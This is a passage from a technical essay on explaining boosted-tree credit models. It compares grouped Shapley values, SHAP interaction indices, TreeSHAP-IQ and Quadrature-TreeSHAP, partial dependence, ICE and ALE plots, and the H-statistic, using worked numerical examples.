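Nair and colleagues group features mainly because replacing only one of two strongly correlated features can create an artificial record unlike any in the training data, and the model's output is unreliable for such records. For applicant 2, the calculation with separate features includes a record with four accounts past due and no amount past due. Replacing all three past-due measures together avoids this. Sudjianto and Burakov give a stricter case, in which utilization is the balance divided by the limit, so changing only one of the three produces an impossible record. Grouping does not prevent implausible combinations across groups, such as a very new credit file with a long record of delinquencies.

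Many lenders group features later, by adding up the values assigned to individual features, as in the earlier example of a denial notice. FinRegLab calls this the most common approach, and Upstart, a company that uses AI models for consumer lending, describes doing it in *How AI generates more accurate and explainable Adverse Action Notices*. The sums are valid shares of the gap, but they can differ from the values calculated by treating each group as a single unit. In the table above, applicant 2's value for credit age rises from 1.565 to 1.785 when groups are treated as single units, even though credit age is the only feature in its group.

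The discrepancy comes from joint effects of three or more features. Suppose the score rises by 3 points only when a file is young and two past-due measures are both bad. If those points are divided among the three features, each gets 1, so past-due debt totals 2 and file age gets 1. If they are divided between the two groups, past-due debt and file age, each gets 1.5. Adding up feature values gives past-due debt more weight because the lender measures it in two columns. A joint effect of two features causes no discrepancy. If both belong to one group, that group gets the whole effect either way, and if they belong to different groups, each group gets half.

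For a boosted model with trees of depth 2, the two calculations therefore agree exactly if they treat absent features the same way. With deeper trees they can differ, and Sudjianto and Burakov warn that lenders cannot generally get group values by adding up TreeSHAP output. According to FinRegLab, some lenders have begun to use Owen values. These are calculated using only orders in which a group's features enter together, so the features' values add up to the group's value.

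Grouping also loses detail. The lender can't tell from a large share for revolving credit whether to write "utilization too high", "balance too high" or "limit too low" on the notice.

### The cost of an exact answer

Each feature can take either the applicant's value or the reference's, so K features produce 2^K records to score. Ten features need 1,024 evaluations and twenty need about a million, which Nair and colleagues consider manageable, but fifty would need about 10^15. They argue that a model with more than twenty features will usually contain correlated sets, which the lender should combine anyway. Their five groups need only 32 evaluations. Sudjianto, who also co-authored the 2022 paper, and Burakov used six groups, which need 64 evaluations for each reference. They compared each simulated applicant with 50 approved records, for a total of about 3,200 evaluations per applicant.

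Exact Shapley values also take less computation when each interaction in a model involves only a few features. If the model is a known sum of two-feature functions, each pair needs four evaluations, or 4,900 for all the pairs among fifty features. Boosted trees have a similar advantage because each leaf depends on no more features than the depth of its tree. The version of TreeSHAP that lenders often use for XGBoost models, which FinRegLab calls the Interventional Tree Explainer, uses this structure to compute Baseline Shapley values for each reference record and average them. Lenders can therefore compute exact values for separate features in these models, so the main reason to group features first is to get more meaningful shares.

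### The objection to jumps in tree models

Nair and colleagues have a reservation about tree models themselves, because they want a default probability to change continuously with a continuous feature. A tree's output is constant within each region and jumps at the boundary, so two applicants on opposite sides can have very different scores however similar they are. They think a lender could not justify such a rule to an applicant. They accept that the jumps may be small when a model adds up many trees, but say the conceptual problem remains.

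This objection applies more to the model than to the division. Baseline Shapley divides a jump as exactly as any other gap, but it can't make the jump reasonable. Feng and colleagues, including Nair, recommended the method a few months later because tree models are so widespread.

Sudjianto and Burakov have since applied the grouped version to XGBoost models in their simulated credit bureau, where the true risk formula is known and contains interactions. Using the same references, the fitted model and the true formula gave the same leading reason for 93.2 percent of declined applicants. Models from two other boosting libraries, LightGBM and CatBoost, gave the same leading reason as XGBoost for 94 to 97 percent of applicants. So the method gives consistent leading reasons for boosted trees, at least with six groups and well-fitted models.

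### What a lender gains and gives up

The main attraction is that the division is complete, which a model validator can check by adding up the shares.

Averaging over the orders also counts each joint effect once. Replacing one feature at a time and recording how far the score falls can count a joint effect twice or miss it entirely. In the earlier model where both problems are needed, that method assigns the two features a total of 8 for a gap of 4. In the model where either problem is enough, it leaves the whole gap unexplained. With averaging, the lender also does not have to decide which feature was the real cause of an effect that needed both.

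The result also fits the short list on a denial notice, and the official commentary doesn't require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Ten groups have 45 possible pairs, and a list including them would be harder to rank and explain plainly. However, Shanklin and colleagues question whether the largest shares should determine which reasons appear.

But once the joint effect is divided, the lender cannot see how large it was. In the small tree, the joint effect is 0.6, the difference between file age's two figures of 1.1 and 0.5. File age's share shows only their average, 0.8.

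A feature's share can also look odd when shown without the feature it interacts with. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, one declined applicant had a credit file more than 24 years old, yet file age added 0.40 to the score gap. This is because the comparison records' files averaged under seven years, and a young file lowers risk in the simulation when utilization is high. The share is correct, but an applicant who saw "file age" on a notice would probably conclude that the file was too new.

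To compute the shares exactly from the corners, a lender has to score every corner, and those scores are enough to work out every joint effect between the applicant and the reference. The lender loses this information when it averages the differences and keeps only the averages.

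## The case for measuring interactions separately

A lender could report joint effects separately instead of dividing them among the features. The usual tool for tree models is the SHAP interaction value, which gives each pair of features its own number for each applicant.

### A number for each pair

The presence of one feature can change how much another contributes to the score. For features i and j, and a set S of other features already present, the change is

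$$\delta_{ij}(S) = \bigl[v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{j\})\bigr] - \bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The first bracket is i's contribution when j is present, and the second is i's contribution when j is absent. Exchanging i and j gives the same result. When S is empty, δ is simply the joint contribution m({i,j}) from earlier. Otherwise it may depend on S, because a third feature can strengthen or weaken the pair's effect. The Shapley interaction index averages δ over all possible sets of other features:

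$$I_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-2)!}{(M-1)!}\,\delta_{ij}(S)$$

The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in S enter before the pair, if the pair enters as a single unit and the order of entry is random. The game theorist Guillermo Owen proposed the index for pairs in 1972, and Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens extended it to larger groups in 1999. Lundberg and colleagues applied it to tree models in the 2018 paper that introduced TreeSHAP.

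They arrange the results in a matrix with one row and one column per feature. Each pair has two cells, and each cell holds half of the pair's index, so Φ_ij = Φ_ji = I_ij/2. The diagonal holds the main effects, which are what remains of each SHAP value after subtracting the other cells in its row:

$$\Phi_{ii} = \phi_i - \sum_{j \neq i} \Phi_{ij}$$

Each row therefore adds up to a SHAP value, and the whole matrix adds up to the gap between the applicant and the reference. For the small tree with file age and utilization, the matrix is:

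| | File age | Utilization | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|
| File age | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Utilization | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The interaction of 0.6 is the sum of the two off-diagonal cells, so reading only one of them understates it by half.

### The three models told apart

The three credit models with SHAP values of 2 and 2 have very different matrices. With only two features, S can only be the empty set, so no averaging is necessary. In the model −3 + 4AB, where the score rises only if both problems are present, δ is 1 + 3 + 3 − 3 = 4. Each off-diagonal cell gets 2, so both main effects are 0. In the model where either problem is enough, δ is 1 − 1 − 1 − 3 = −4. Each off-diagonal cell gets −2, so each main effect is 2 + 2 = 4.

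| Model | Main effects | Total interaction | Fall in score after correcting one feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive: −3 + 2A + 2B | 2 and 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Both needed: −3 + 4AB | 0 and 0 | +4 | 4 |
| Either enough: −3, plus 4 if A or B | 4 and 4 | −4 | 0 |

The sign of an interaction shows whether two problems together add more risk than the sum of their separate effects (positive) or overlap, so that the second adds less once the first is there (negative). Overlap is likely when features measure nearly the same thing, and credit files have many such features, including the number of past-due accounts and the amount past due. In *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019) found that most of the influential pairs in a random forest that predicts house prices overlapped, which they attribute to correlation between the features.

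The last column of the table follows directly from the matrix. If a model has no joint effects of three or more features, returning feature i to its reference value removes its main effect and the whole of each interaction that involves it. The score then falls by

$$\Phi_{ii} + 2\sum_{j \neq i}\Phi_{ij}$$

In the small tree, paying down the card balances lowers the score by 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, from 0.9 to 0.1. An applicant could not have worked this out from utilization's SHAP value of 0.5. When a model's interactions involve only pairs of features, the matrix recovers all the interaction information that SHAP values lose.

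### What happens when three features act together

Many boosted credit models use trees deeper than two levels, which can contain three-way effects. Let C equal 1 if the applicant has a recent late payment, and suppose the score is −5 + 6ABC. An applicant with a short file, high utilization and a recent late payment scores 1, and everyone else scores −5, so no single feature or pair of features has any effect on its own.

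The matrix has no cell for a three-way interaction. For the pair A and B, δ is 0 when C is absent and 6 when C is present, so the average is 3. The other two pairs also get 3, which brings the total for the pairs to 9. The whole gap is only 6, so the main effects must add up to −3. Each feature has a SHAP value of 2 and two off-diagonal cells of 1.5, so its main effect is 2 − 3 = −1. A loan officer would read this as evidence that a late payment by itself makes the applicant safer and that any two of the problems raise the score, but neither is true of the model.

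A pair's index includes half of every three-way effect that contains the pair, a third of every such four-way effect, and so on. Each main effect loses a sixth of every three-way effect that involves the feature and a quarter of every such four-way effect. SHAP interaction values therefore separate pairwise effects from main effects but still mix higher-order effects into both.

A three-way effect can also hide interactions completely. Dhamdhere and colleagues give the example of majority voting. An equivalent credit rule raises the score by 6 when at least two of three warning signs, A, B and C, are present. If C is absent, A and B have a joint effect of +6, because the score rises only when both are present. If C is present, either one is enough, and their joint effect is −6. These effects average to zero, so for an applicant with all three warning signs, the matrix shows no interactions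 and a main effect of 2 for each feature, as it would for an additive model. From that matrix, the applicant would expect correcting one problem to lower the score by 2, but the score would not change because two warning signs would remain.

### Why the axioms allow several answers

When each feature gets a single number, the axioms determine how to divide the three-way effect of 6. Features outside the interaction get 0, symmetry makes the three shares equal, and local accuracy (called efficiency in game theory) makes them add up to 6, so each of the three features must get 2.

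Once pairs receive numbers too, there are two unknowns, s for each feature and p for each pair. The axioms still give only one equation, 3s + 3p = 6, so every value of s has a matching p. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) explains that the usual axioms therefore allow many interaction indices. Each proposal needs a further condition to single one out.

*From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) extends SHAP interaction values to groups of up to n features. Its n-Shapley values assign the Shapley interaction index to groups of n features, then adjust the values of smaller groups so that all the values add up to the score. SHAP values are the case n = 1, and SHAP interaction values are n = 2. Using n = 3 fixes the problem in the example above. The triple gets its index of 6, each pair loses half of that, going from 3 to 0, and each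 feature gains a sixth of it, going from −1 to 0. The fractions −1/2 and 1/6 come from the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that gives the corrections at every order.

Shapley-Taylor, the index that Dhamdhere and colleagues propose, sets a maximum group size and never assigns the joint effect of a larger group to groups below that maximum. With pairs as the maximum, each feature's main effect is the change in score when that feature enters first, and all joint effects go to pairs. If the features enter in random order, the last two members of a trio to enter receive the whole three-way effect as a pair. Each of the three pairs is equally likely to be last, so each gets a third of the effect, or 2.

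Faith-Shap treats an explanation as an approximation of the model. Tsai and colleagues use weighted least squares to find the main effects and pair effects whose sums come closest to v(S) across all sets S, while requiring an exact match for the empty and full sets. For the three-way effect, this gives −1 per feature and 3 per pair. The approximation is then −1 with one feature present and +1 with two, while the true value is 0 in both cases. Shapley-Taylor's values are exact with one feature present but off by 2 with two features present, so their total squared error is twice that of Faith-Shap. The strange negative main effects in Faith-Shap result from seeking a better overall fit.

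On this example Faith-Shap and SHAP interaction values agree, but they differ for effects of four or more features.

| Index, limited to pairs | Three-way effect of 6: each pair | Three-way effect of 6: each feature | Four-way effect of 12: each pair | Four-way effect of 12: each feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP interaction values (n-Shapley, n = 2) | 3 | −1 | 4 | −3 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
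| Faith-Shap | 3 | −1 | 3.6 | −2.4 |

Shapley-Taylor looks most sensible here, but Tsai and colleagues constructed a case where it does badly. Eleven people work on a project that needs at least two of them. Each person adds 1 to the payoff, and each pair subtracts 0.1 through friction, so the full team produces 11 − 5.5 = 5.5. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.091, close to the actual figures. Shapley-Taylor gives each person 0, because one person alone produces nothing, and must then give each pair +0.1, which makes friction look like a benefit. SHAP interaction values give each pair 0. Shapley-Taylor does better on the rule with two of three warning signs, where it assigns 2 to each pair while Faith-Shap and SHAP interaction values report no interaction.

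A lender can avoid choosing among the three indices if it reports effects for groups of features up to the size of the largest group that acts jointly in the model. Bordt and von Luxburg proved that all three indices then give the same numbers, which are the model's actual main and joint effects, provided that absent features take values independently of the known ones. Pairs are enough for trees of depth 2, but trees of depth 3 also require triples, which with fifty features means up to 20,875 numbers per applicant. Like SHAP values, these effects still depend on the reference.

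### How TreeSHAP-IQ works at one leaf

*Beyond TreeSHAP* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2024) introduced TreeSHAP-IQ, an algorithm that computes exact interactions of any order for tree ensembles. Like TreeSHAP, it uses the fact that a model's score is a sum of leaf values.

In the small tree, the leaf for young files with high utilization has a correction of 0.9. As before, 30 percent of training records have young files, and 40 percent of those have high utilization. With neither feature present, the leaf contributes its correction multiplied by the proportion of records that reach it, or 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.108. When file age becomes present and the applicant has a young file, the applicant is certain to take this branch, so the algorithm removes the 30 percent weight by multiplying the contribution by 1/0.3. Utilization works the same way, with a multiplier of 1/0.4. The multiplier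 is 0 if the applicant fails a feature's test and 1 if the feature does not appear on the path.

Writing q for these multipliers and R for the starting contribution, the joint effect of the two features at this leaf is

$$R\,(q_i - 1)(q_j - 1) = 0.108 \times 2.333 \times 1.5 = 0.378$$

Calculating 0.9 − 0.36 − 0.27 + 0.108 directly from the four values gives the same figure. Adding the products for the other three leaves gives the pair's interaction in the whole tree. If either feature is missing from a leaf's path, its factor is 1 − 1 = 0, so a leaf can contribute only to interactions among features on its path.

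On longer paths, the joint effect also depends on which of the path's other features are present. TreeSHAP-IQ stores each leaf's multipliers as factors of a polynomial. Each coefficient of the polynomial sums the terms for feature sets of one size, and the algorithm then weights these sums as the index requires. It needs one pass through the tree per applicant. The computation grows with the number of leaves, the tree's depth, and the number of groups that contain a given feature. With fifty features, each feature belongs to 49 pairs and 1,176 triples.

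### German Credit

Muschalik and colleagues applied the algorithm to several public datasets, including German Credit, which has 1,000 applicants and 20 features. For one applicant, the absence of a checking account had a strong effect of its own, while the credit amount mattered mainly through its interactions. Its interaction with the installment rate raised the model's output, and its interaction with the loan's duration lowered it. Opposing effects partly cancel in a SHAP value, so a list ranked by SHAP values could have greatly understated the credit amount's importance to this prediction.

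For another plot, they computed all interactions of up to seven features for a single applicant. The effects were already small for groups of five features and virtually absent for groups of six and seven. They suggest using such a plot to choose the largest group size worth reporting, which would be five in this case.

The result suggests that interactions don't continue indefinitely, but that measuring only pairs may not be enough. If three-way and four-way effects matter, a matrix of pairs still mixes them into its cells. Twenty features have 21,699 groups of up to five, more than 20 times the number of applicants in the dataset. The result also comes from only one applicant and one fitted model, and German Credit is far smaller than a commercial lender's data.

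### What the calculation costs in 2026

Computing interactions used to be slow. In the TreeExplainer paper, Lundberg and colleagues estimated that low-noise sampling would take more than three years of processor time to compute interaction values for their kidney disease data, compared with almost two days for ordinary SHAP values. Their exact method for trees runs TreeSHAP twice for each feature, with that feature fixed as present and then as absent. A pair's entry in the interaction matrix is half the difference between the two runs in the other feature's SHAP value. A model with 100 features needs 200 runs per applicant, which would take about 16 seconds at the 0.08 seconds per run they reported for a model with 1,000 trees of depth 10.

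In May 2026, Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, published a much faster method. Suppose each of the other features is present with probability p, independently of the rest. The expected joint effect of i and j is then a function of p, and its integral is the Shapley interaction index:

$$I_{ij} = \int_0^1 \mathbb{E}_p\bigl[\delta_{ij}(S)\bigr]\,dp$$

This works because a particular set S occurs with probability p^|S| (1 − p)^(M−2−|S|), and integrating this from 0 to 1 gives exactly the weight of S in the index. In the example with the three-way effect of 6, the joint effect of A and B is 6 when C is present and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is 6p, which integrates to 3. For the rule with two of three warning signs, the expected value is 6(1 − p) − 6p, which integrates to zero.

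At a single leaf, the expression inside the integral is a polynomial:

$$R\,(q_i - 1)(q_j - 1)\prod_{k}\bigl[1 + p\,(q_k - 1)\bigr]$$

where k runs over the other features on the path. Gauss-Legendre quadrature, a standard technique for numerical integration, finds the integral of a polynomial from its values at a few fixed points. With n points it is exact up to degree 2n − 1. Wettenstein and colleagues always use eight, which makes pair values exact for paths with up to 17 different features, apart from rounding. In their tests on deeper trees, using more than eight points brought no practical improvement. For trees of depth 3, a single point at p = 1/2 would be enough. Using the same eight points for every leaf also suits modern processors, which can apply one instruction to several numbers at once.

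The tests measured the time to compute pair values for 100 records with 12 XGBoost models. On a CPU, the older method finished within ten minutes for ten of the models, and the new method was 3.8 to 58 times faster on those ten, with a median of about 13. The gain on GPUs was less consistent, and the new method was slower for three of the 11 models compared. The CPU version has replaced the TreeSHAP code in XGBoost for the release after 3.2.0. Users of the SHAP library also benefit, because the library calls XGBoost's code for these models.

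One of the test models predicts income from 14 features in census data, using 1,000 trees with up to 16 levels and about 600 leaves each. Computing pair values for 100 people took 32.5 seconds with the old method and 2.4 seconds with the new one, or 24 milliseconds per person. A credit model with 1,000 trees of depth 3 has at most 8,000 leaves in total, compared with roughly 600,000 in the test model, so a lender using it could compute the full matrix of pair values for every applicant it declines. Computing time is no longer a good reason to leave out pair effects for boosted trees of this kind.

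Values for larger groups of features can still be slow to compute in deep trees. A Python version of the new method took 37.6 seconds to compute three-way values for one person from the same census model. For trees with at most six levels, it took about a hundredth of a second.

Quadrature-TreeSHAP also covers only the version of SHAP that fills in absent features by weighting the branches of each tree. Many lenders instead compare applicants with actual approved records. For that version, *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) derives an exact method that passes once over a tree's leaves for each group of features. A lender with many reference records would have to repeat the calculation for each one.

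Thies and colleagues developed this method as part of ProxySHAP, which estimates interactions for any type of model. ProxySHAP scores a sample of feature subsets with the original model, trains boosted trees to predict those scores from which features are present, and computes the trees' interactions exactly. It can then use the same sample to estimate what the trees missed. This correction helps most when there are few features, and the researchers recommend it mainly for models with fewer than 30. For interactions among three or more features, it can add more noise than it removes. Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower errors than the best earlier estimators. A lender with boosted trees can compute the values directly, without the estimation that a neural network would require.

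### Reading 1,225 pairs

Fifty features form 1,225 pairs, so the matrix contains 1,275 different numbers for each applicant, including the main effects. Pairs that never share a path get zero, but that may not shorten the list much. A tree of depth 3 can place up to ten pairs on shared paths, so a thousand such trees could easily include all 1,225. The list of triples shrinks more, because each tree can include at most four, which limits a thousand trees to 4,000 of the 19,600 possible.

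Several kinds of plot make these numbers manageable. In a network plot, each feature is a circle whose size shows its main effect, and the thickness of the line between two circles shows the interaction between those features. In the plot for the German Credit applicant, the two large interactions involving the credit amount are easy to find. A stacked bar plot gives each feature one bar, with different colors for its main effect and its shares of pair effects, three-way effects and so on. The pieces add up to the SHAP value, but the bar doesn't show which other features were involved. *shapiq* (Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues, 2024) is a free Python package that computes all three indices and draws these plots. It works directly with XGBoost and LightGBM models and can also rank interactions by their average size over many predictions.

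Plots of one feature pair across many people are easier to read. Lundberg and colleagues fitted a boosted survival model to health data on 9,932 people and plotted the main effect of blood pressure separately from its interaction with age. The main effect formed nearly a single curve, and the interaction with age accounted for most of the vertical spread in the original SHAP dependence plot. A model validator could check a handful of important pairs of credit features in the same way.

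Published credit studies often do not measure interactions separately. *Interpretable Credit Default Prediction with Ensemble Learning and SHAP* (2025) looks for them in SHAP dependence plots of external credit scores. Among applicants with the same score, the score's SHAP value still varied with a second feature, especially when scores were low, but a dependence plot does not isolate the size of the joint effect. *Explainable AI in Credit Risk Management* (2021) also reads interactions from dependence plots, for the loan amount. It had more than 100,000 test records but computed SHAP values for only 100 of them because the general-purpose SHAP method was too slow.

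*On the Art and Science of Machine Learning Explanations* (2018) instead trains a single tree of depth 3 to imitate a model of credit card default, then reads possible interactions from the tree's branches. One branch suggests that the most recent repayment status and the amount of an earlier payment jointly produce very low predicted risk. The tree fits on one page, but it is a rough copy of the model, and two splits on the same branch do not prove that the features interact. The study's suggested reasons for declining a customer, such as a most recent payment that is two months late, still involve only one feature each.

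There is little evidence on whether people understand interaction values. Lundberg and colleagues showed 34 online participants a model in which fever and cough together raised the risk of a disease by 60 points, and asked them to divide those points between the two symptoms. An equal split was the most common answer. This supports SHAP's rule for sharing a joint effect, but the participants had no option to assign the points to the combination of symptoms. Muschalik and colleagues call for user studies to test whether higher-order explanations improve understanding.

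Even the interaction between a single pair of features can be confusing. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* fitted an explainable boosting machine, a type of model whose pairwise effects are easy to plot. The plot for loan amount and income suggested that people with small loans and high incomes were more likely to default than people with large loans and low incomes. The separate plots for the two features showed the expected pattern, with risk rising with loan amount and falling with income. In response, the study used far fewer features to reduce the number of interactions.

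There may be a simpler explanation, because plots of this kind normally show only the pair's own term, which is a correction added to the two main effects. Suppose a small loan lowers the risk score by 0.5, a high income lowers it by 0.4, and the pair's term raises it by 0.2. The pair plot would show added risk for people with both, although the three terms together lower the score by 0.7. An analyst has to add the main effects back in to see how the model treats this group.

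## The case for partial dependence and related plots

SHAP values and SHAP interaction values both divide one applicant's score into parts. Partial dependence and related plots instead show how the score responds as a feature changes. Analysts who prefer these plots want to know things that a breakdown of one applicant's score can't show, such as whether risk rises steadily with utilization or jumps at 80 percent, and whether it rises faster for people with short credit histories.

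### One-way and two-way partial dependence

The most widely used plot of this kind shows partial dependence, which the statistician Jerome Friedman (2001) introduced in *Greedy function approximation*, a founding paper of gradient boosting. The partial dependence of feature j at the value v is the model's average output when every record has that value:

$$PD_j(v) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(v,\, x_{i,-j})$$

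Here x with the subscript i,−j is record i without feature j. For utilization in a boosted credit model, the procedure is:

1. Take a sample of records, such as 10,000 past applicants, and choose the utilization values to plot.
2. Set utilization to the first value in every record and leave all other features as they are.
3. Run the edited records through all the trees and average the log-odds scores.
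4. Repeat for each value and plot the averages.

A two-way plot varies two features at once. With 20 values for each feature, it needs 400 averages, which analysts usually draw as a heat map. In the small tree used earlier, 30 percent of records have young files, so the one-way curve for utilization rises from −0.25 (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × (−0.4)) to 0.13.

A tree model's output changes only where some tree splits, so the best values to plot are the split thresholds. Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker (2026), in *Woodelf++*, did this for transaction amounts in a fraud model. Their plot reproduced every jump from 66 points, while a plot with 100 evenly spaced points blurred some of them. Their method was also faster than scikit-learn, taking 12 seconds instead of 59 minutes to compute all the one-way curves at every threshold for a model with 397 features and 472,432 records. For two-way plots of all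 pairs, with five values per feature, they estimated 35 days for scikit-learn and measured 19 seconds for their method.

Friedman also proposed a shortcut for trees, which weights branches by their training records, as TreeSHAP does. It can give different curves for two trees that make identical predictions. The small tree splits on file age first, and 40 percent of its young files have high utilization, so the shortcut gives young files a value of 0.42. Suppose that 20 percent of old files have high utilization, which makes the overall rate 26 percent. For a tree with the same four leaf values that splits on utilization first, the shortcut would give young files 0.31, which is the exact partial dependence. A lender with enough computing time for the exact calculation should use it.

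Partial dependence and SHAP use the same averages. If the reference is a sample of records, v({j}) is the height of the one-way partial dependence curve at the applicant's value, and v({j,k}) is the value of the two-way plot at the applicant's pair of values. *SHAP for additively modeled features in a boosted trees model* (Mayer, 2022) proved that if a feature has no interactions, its SHAP dependence plot has the same shape as its partial dependence curve.

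### When averaging hides everything

Suppose a and b are independent, each equals −1 or +1 equally often, and the score is −3 + 2ab. The partial dependence at a = +1 is the average score when a is set to +1 for every applicant. Half the applicants then score −1 and the other half −5, so the average is −3. Setting a to −1 swaps the two halves, and the average is still −3.

| | b = −1 | b = +1 | One-way curve for a |
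|---|---|---|---|
| a = −1 | −1 | −5 | −3 |
| a = +1 | −5 | −1 | −3 |

The one-way curve for b is also flat at −3. Yet changing a moves every applicant's score by 4, which takes the default probability from under 1 percent to 27 percent or the reverse. An analyst who saw only the two one-way curves would conclude that neither feature matters, but the two-way plot immediately shows the effect in its values of −1 and −5.

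*Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2024) lists a property that helps explain the result. If a model multiplies a function of one feature by a function of the others, partial dependence recovers the first function up to a constant multiplier. In the example, the multiplier for a is twice the average of b, which is zero.

Partial cancellation may be more dangerous, because the plot looks informative. If 70 percent of applicants had b = +1, the curve for a would rise from −3.8 to −2.2. It would suggest that a higher a adds 1.6 to the score, when it adds 4 for most people and subtracts 4 for the rest.

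Two-way plots can miss three-way interactions in the same way. If c is a third feature like a and b, and the score is −3 + 2abc, all three two-way plots are flat.

### One line per applicant

The simplest remedy is to skip the averaging. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, proposed individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, which keep one line for each record. The line for applicant i shows f(v, x_{i,−j}) for each value v of feature j, with the rest of that applicant's record unchanged. The partial dependence curve is the average of these lines. For −3 + 2ab, half of feature a's lines rise from −5 to −1 and the other half fall from −1 to −5.

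Goldstein and colleagues tested this on boosted trees fitted to 1,000 simulated records, in which one feature raised the outcome for about half the records and lowered it for the others. The average curve was nearly flat, but the ICE plot showed both rising and falling lines. They found a similar pattern in a model fitted to data from 156 patients in a depression trial. On average, the model predicted the same result from cognitive therapy as from an antidepressant, but for individual patients the predictions differed by up to 3 points in either direction on a standard depression scale. It generally predicted better results from therapy for married patients and from the drug for unmarried ones.

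If a feature has no interactions, its ICE lines are parallel. This can be hard to see when the lines start at different heights, so a centered version subtracts each line's value at one chosen point, usually the feature's lowest value, so that all lines start from zero. Coloring the lines by a second feature, such as file age, can show what separates them. Marking each applicant's actual value on their line also helps, because the training data may include few similar applicants with the other values.

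A plot with ten thousand lines is unreadable, so *On the Art and Science of Machine Learning Explanations* plots lines only for the records at the minimum, maximum and each decile of the model's predictions, along with the average curve. Lines that diverge from the average often indicate an interaction.

Diverging lines show an interaction in the model, but it may not exist among real borrowers, because a flexible model can fit noise. Goldstein and colleagues suggest a visual test. The analyst generates 19 artificial datasets in which the feature has no interactions, refits the model to each, and hides the real plot among the 19 plots from the refitted models. A viewer then tries to pick out the real plot, with a 1 in 20 chance of doing so by luck. The plot from the depression trial was easy to pick out, but one from a model of wine ratings was easy to confuse with the artificial ones. A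 lender should still explain an interaction that fails this test, because it affects applicants' scores.

ICE curves apply the method to a single applicant. The applicant's curve for utilization distinguishes the three earlier models, which all give SHAP values of 2 and 2, because it falls by a different amount in each.

### Correlated features and accumulated local effects

Partial dependence sets the plotted feature to each value in every record, regardless of the record's other features, and averages the model's outputs. When features are correlated, many of the edited records are implausible, but their outputs still count toward the average. The same problem led Nair and colleagues to group features before dividing the score gap.

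Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, showed how correlated features can distort a partial dependence curve, using a tree fitted to 200 records. Two features, x₁ and x₂, were nearly equal in every record, and the true outcome was x₁ + x₂². At low values of x₁, the curve was much too high because it included predictions for low x₁ with high x₂, a combination that never occurred in the data.

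An analyst could instead average the scores of only those people who really have each value. But people with high utilization also tend to have more late payments, so this curve could rise with utilization even if the model ignored utilization altogether. Apley's solution, accumulated local effects (ALE), averages small changes in score instead of the scores themselves:

1. Divide the feature's range into intervals, usually with about the same number of records in each.
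2. Score each record twice, with the feature at the upper and then the lower edge of the record's own interval, and take the difference.
3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from the lowest interval to the value of interest, then shift the whole curve so that it averages zero.

As a formula, before the final shift:

$$ALE_j(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{k(x)} \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i \in \text{interval } k} \bigl[f(z_k, x_{i,-j}) - f(z_{k-1}, x_{i,-j})\bigr]$$

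Interval k runs from z_{k−1} to z_k and contains n_k records, and k(x) is the interval containing x. Each record's feature value changes only slightly, so few edited records are implausible. Both scores use the same person's other features, so the effects of those features cancel in the subtraction unless they interact with the feature being changed. In Apley's example, the ALE curves were close to the true effects.

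ALE also needs fewer model runs than partial dependence. A one-way ALE curve takes two runs per record, regardless of the number of intervals. With 50 plotted values per feature, partial dependence needs 25 times as many runs as ALE for one feature and 625 times as many for a pair.

However, ALE still averages effects. In −3 + 2ab, the average change in score as a goes from −1 to +1 is zero, so the ALE curve for a is flat too. ALE curves can also be hard to interpret when features both interact and correlate. If the score is x₁x₂ and the two features are normally distributed with a positive correlation, partial dependence gives a flat line for x₁ and ALE gives a U-shape. Apley argues that neither curve should be read on its own when interactions are strong. Each interval of an ALE curve also uses different people, so the drop between 90 and 10 percent utilization may not match the change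 in score for any one applicant who paid down that much debt.

Two-way ALE plots, like the pair plots of an explainable boosting machine, leave out the main effects. Apley fitted boosted trees to census records of 30,162 people and plotted the log-odds of earning more than $50,000. For 75-year-olds, the log-odds rose by about 0.6 as weekly hours went from 35 to 80, but the two-way plot of age and hours fell by 0.5 because it left out the main effect of hours. Read alone, that plot could seem to suggest that longer hours went with lower incomes. For 25-year-olds, the two-way plot rose by 0.3, which implies a total rise of about 1.4 once the main effect is added.

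In that dataset, partial dependence gave nearly the same plots as ALE, so correlation does not always cause serious errors. Statisticians also disagree about which method is better in principle. Xin and colleagues cite an argument by Grömping that partial dependence is conceptually sounder. A lender can compute both plots and investigate where they differ. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) used ALE to measure feature importance, because older measures often give very different results when features are highly correlated.

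### The H-statistic

With 1,225 pairs among fifty features, an analyst needs some way to decide which two-way plots to look at. Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, proposed a measure now known as the H-statistic. If two features do not interact, their two-way partial dependence is the sum of their one-way curves. H measures how far the model departs from this:

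$$H_{jk}^2 = \frac{\sum_i \bigl[PD_{jk}(x_{ij},x_{ik}) - PD_j(x_{ij}) - PD_k(x_{ik})\bigr]^2}{\sum_i PD_{jk}(x_{ij},x_{ik})^2}$$

H² is the proportion of the variation in the two-way plot that the one-way curves leave unexplained, after all the functions are shifted to average zero. For −3 + 2ab, the shifted two-way function is 2ab, which is always 2 or −2, and both shifted one-way curves are zero. The numerator and denominator are both 4 per record, so H² = 1 and H = 1, the highest value in a case like this.

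H can also be 1 when an interaction hardly matters, for example when a and b have no effect except a tiny joint one, while a third feature c, also −1 or +1, has a large effect of its own.

| Score | Range of the joint effect of a and b | H | H with the whole score in the denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
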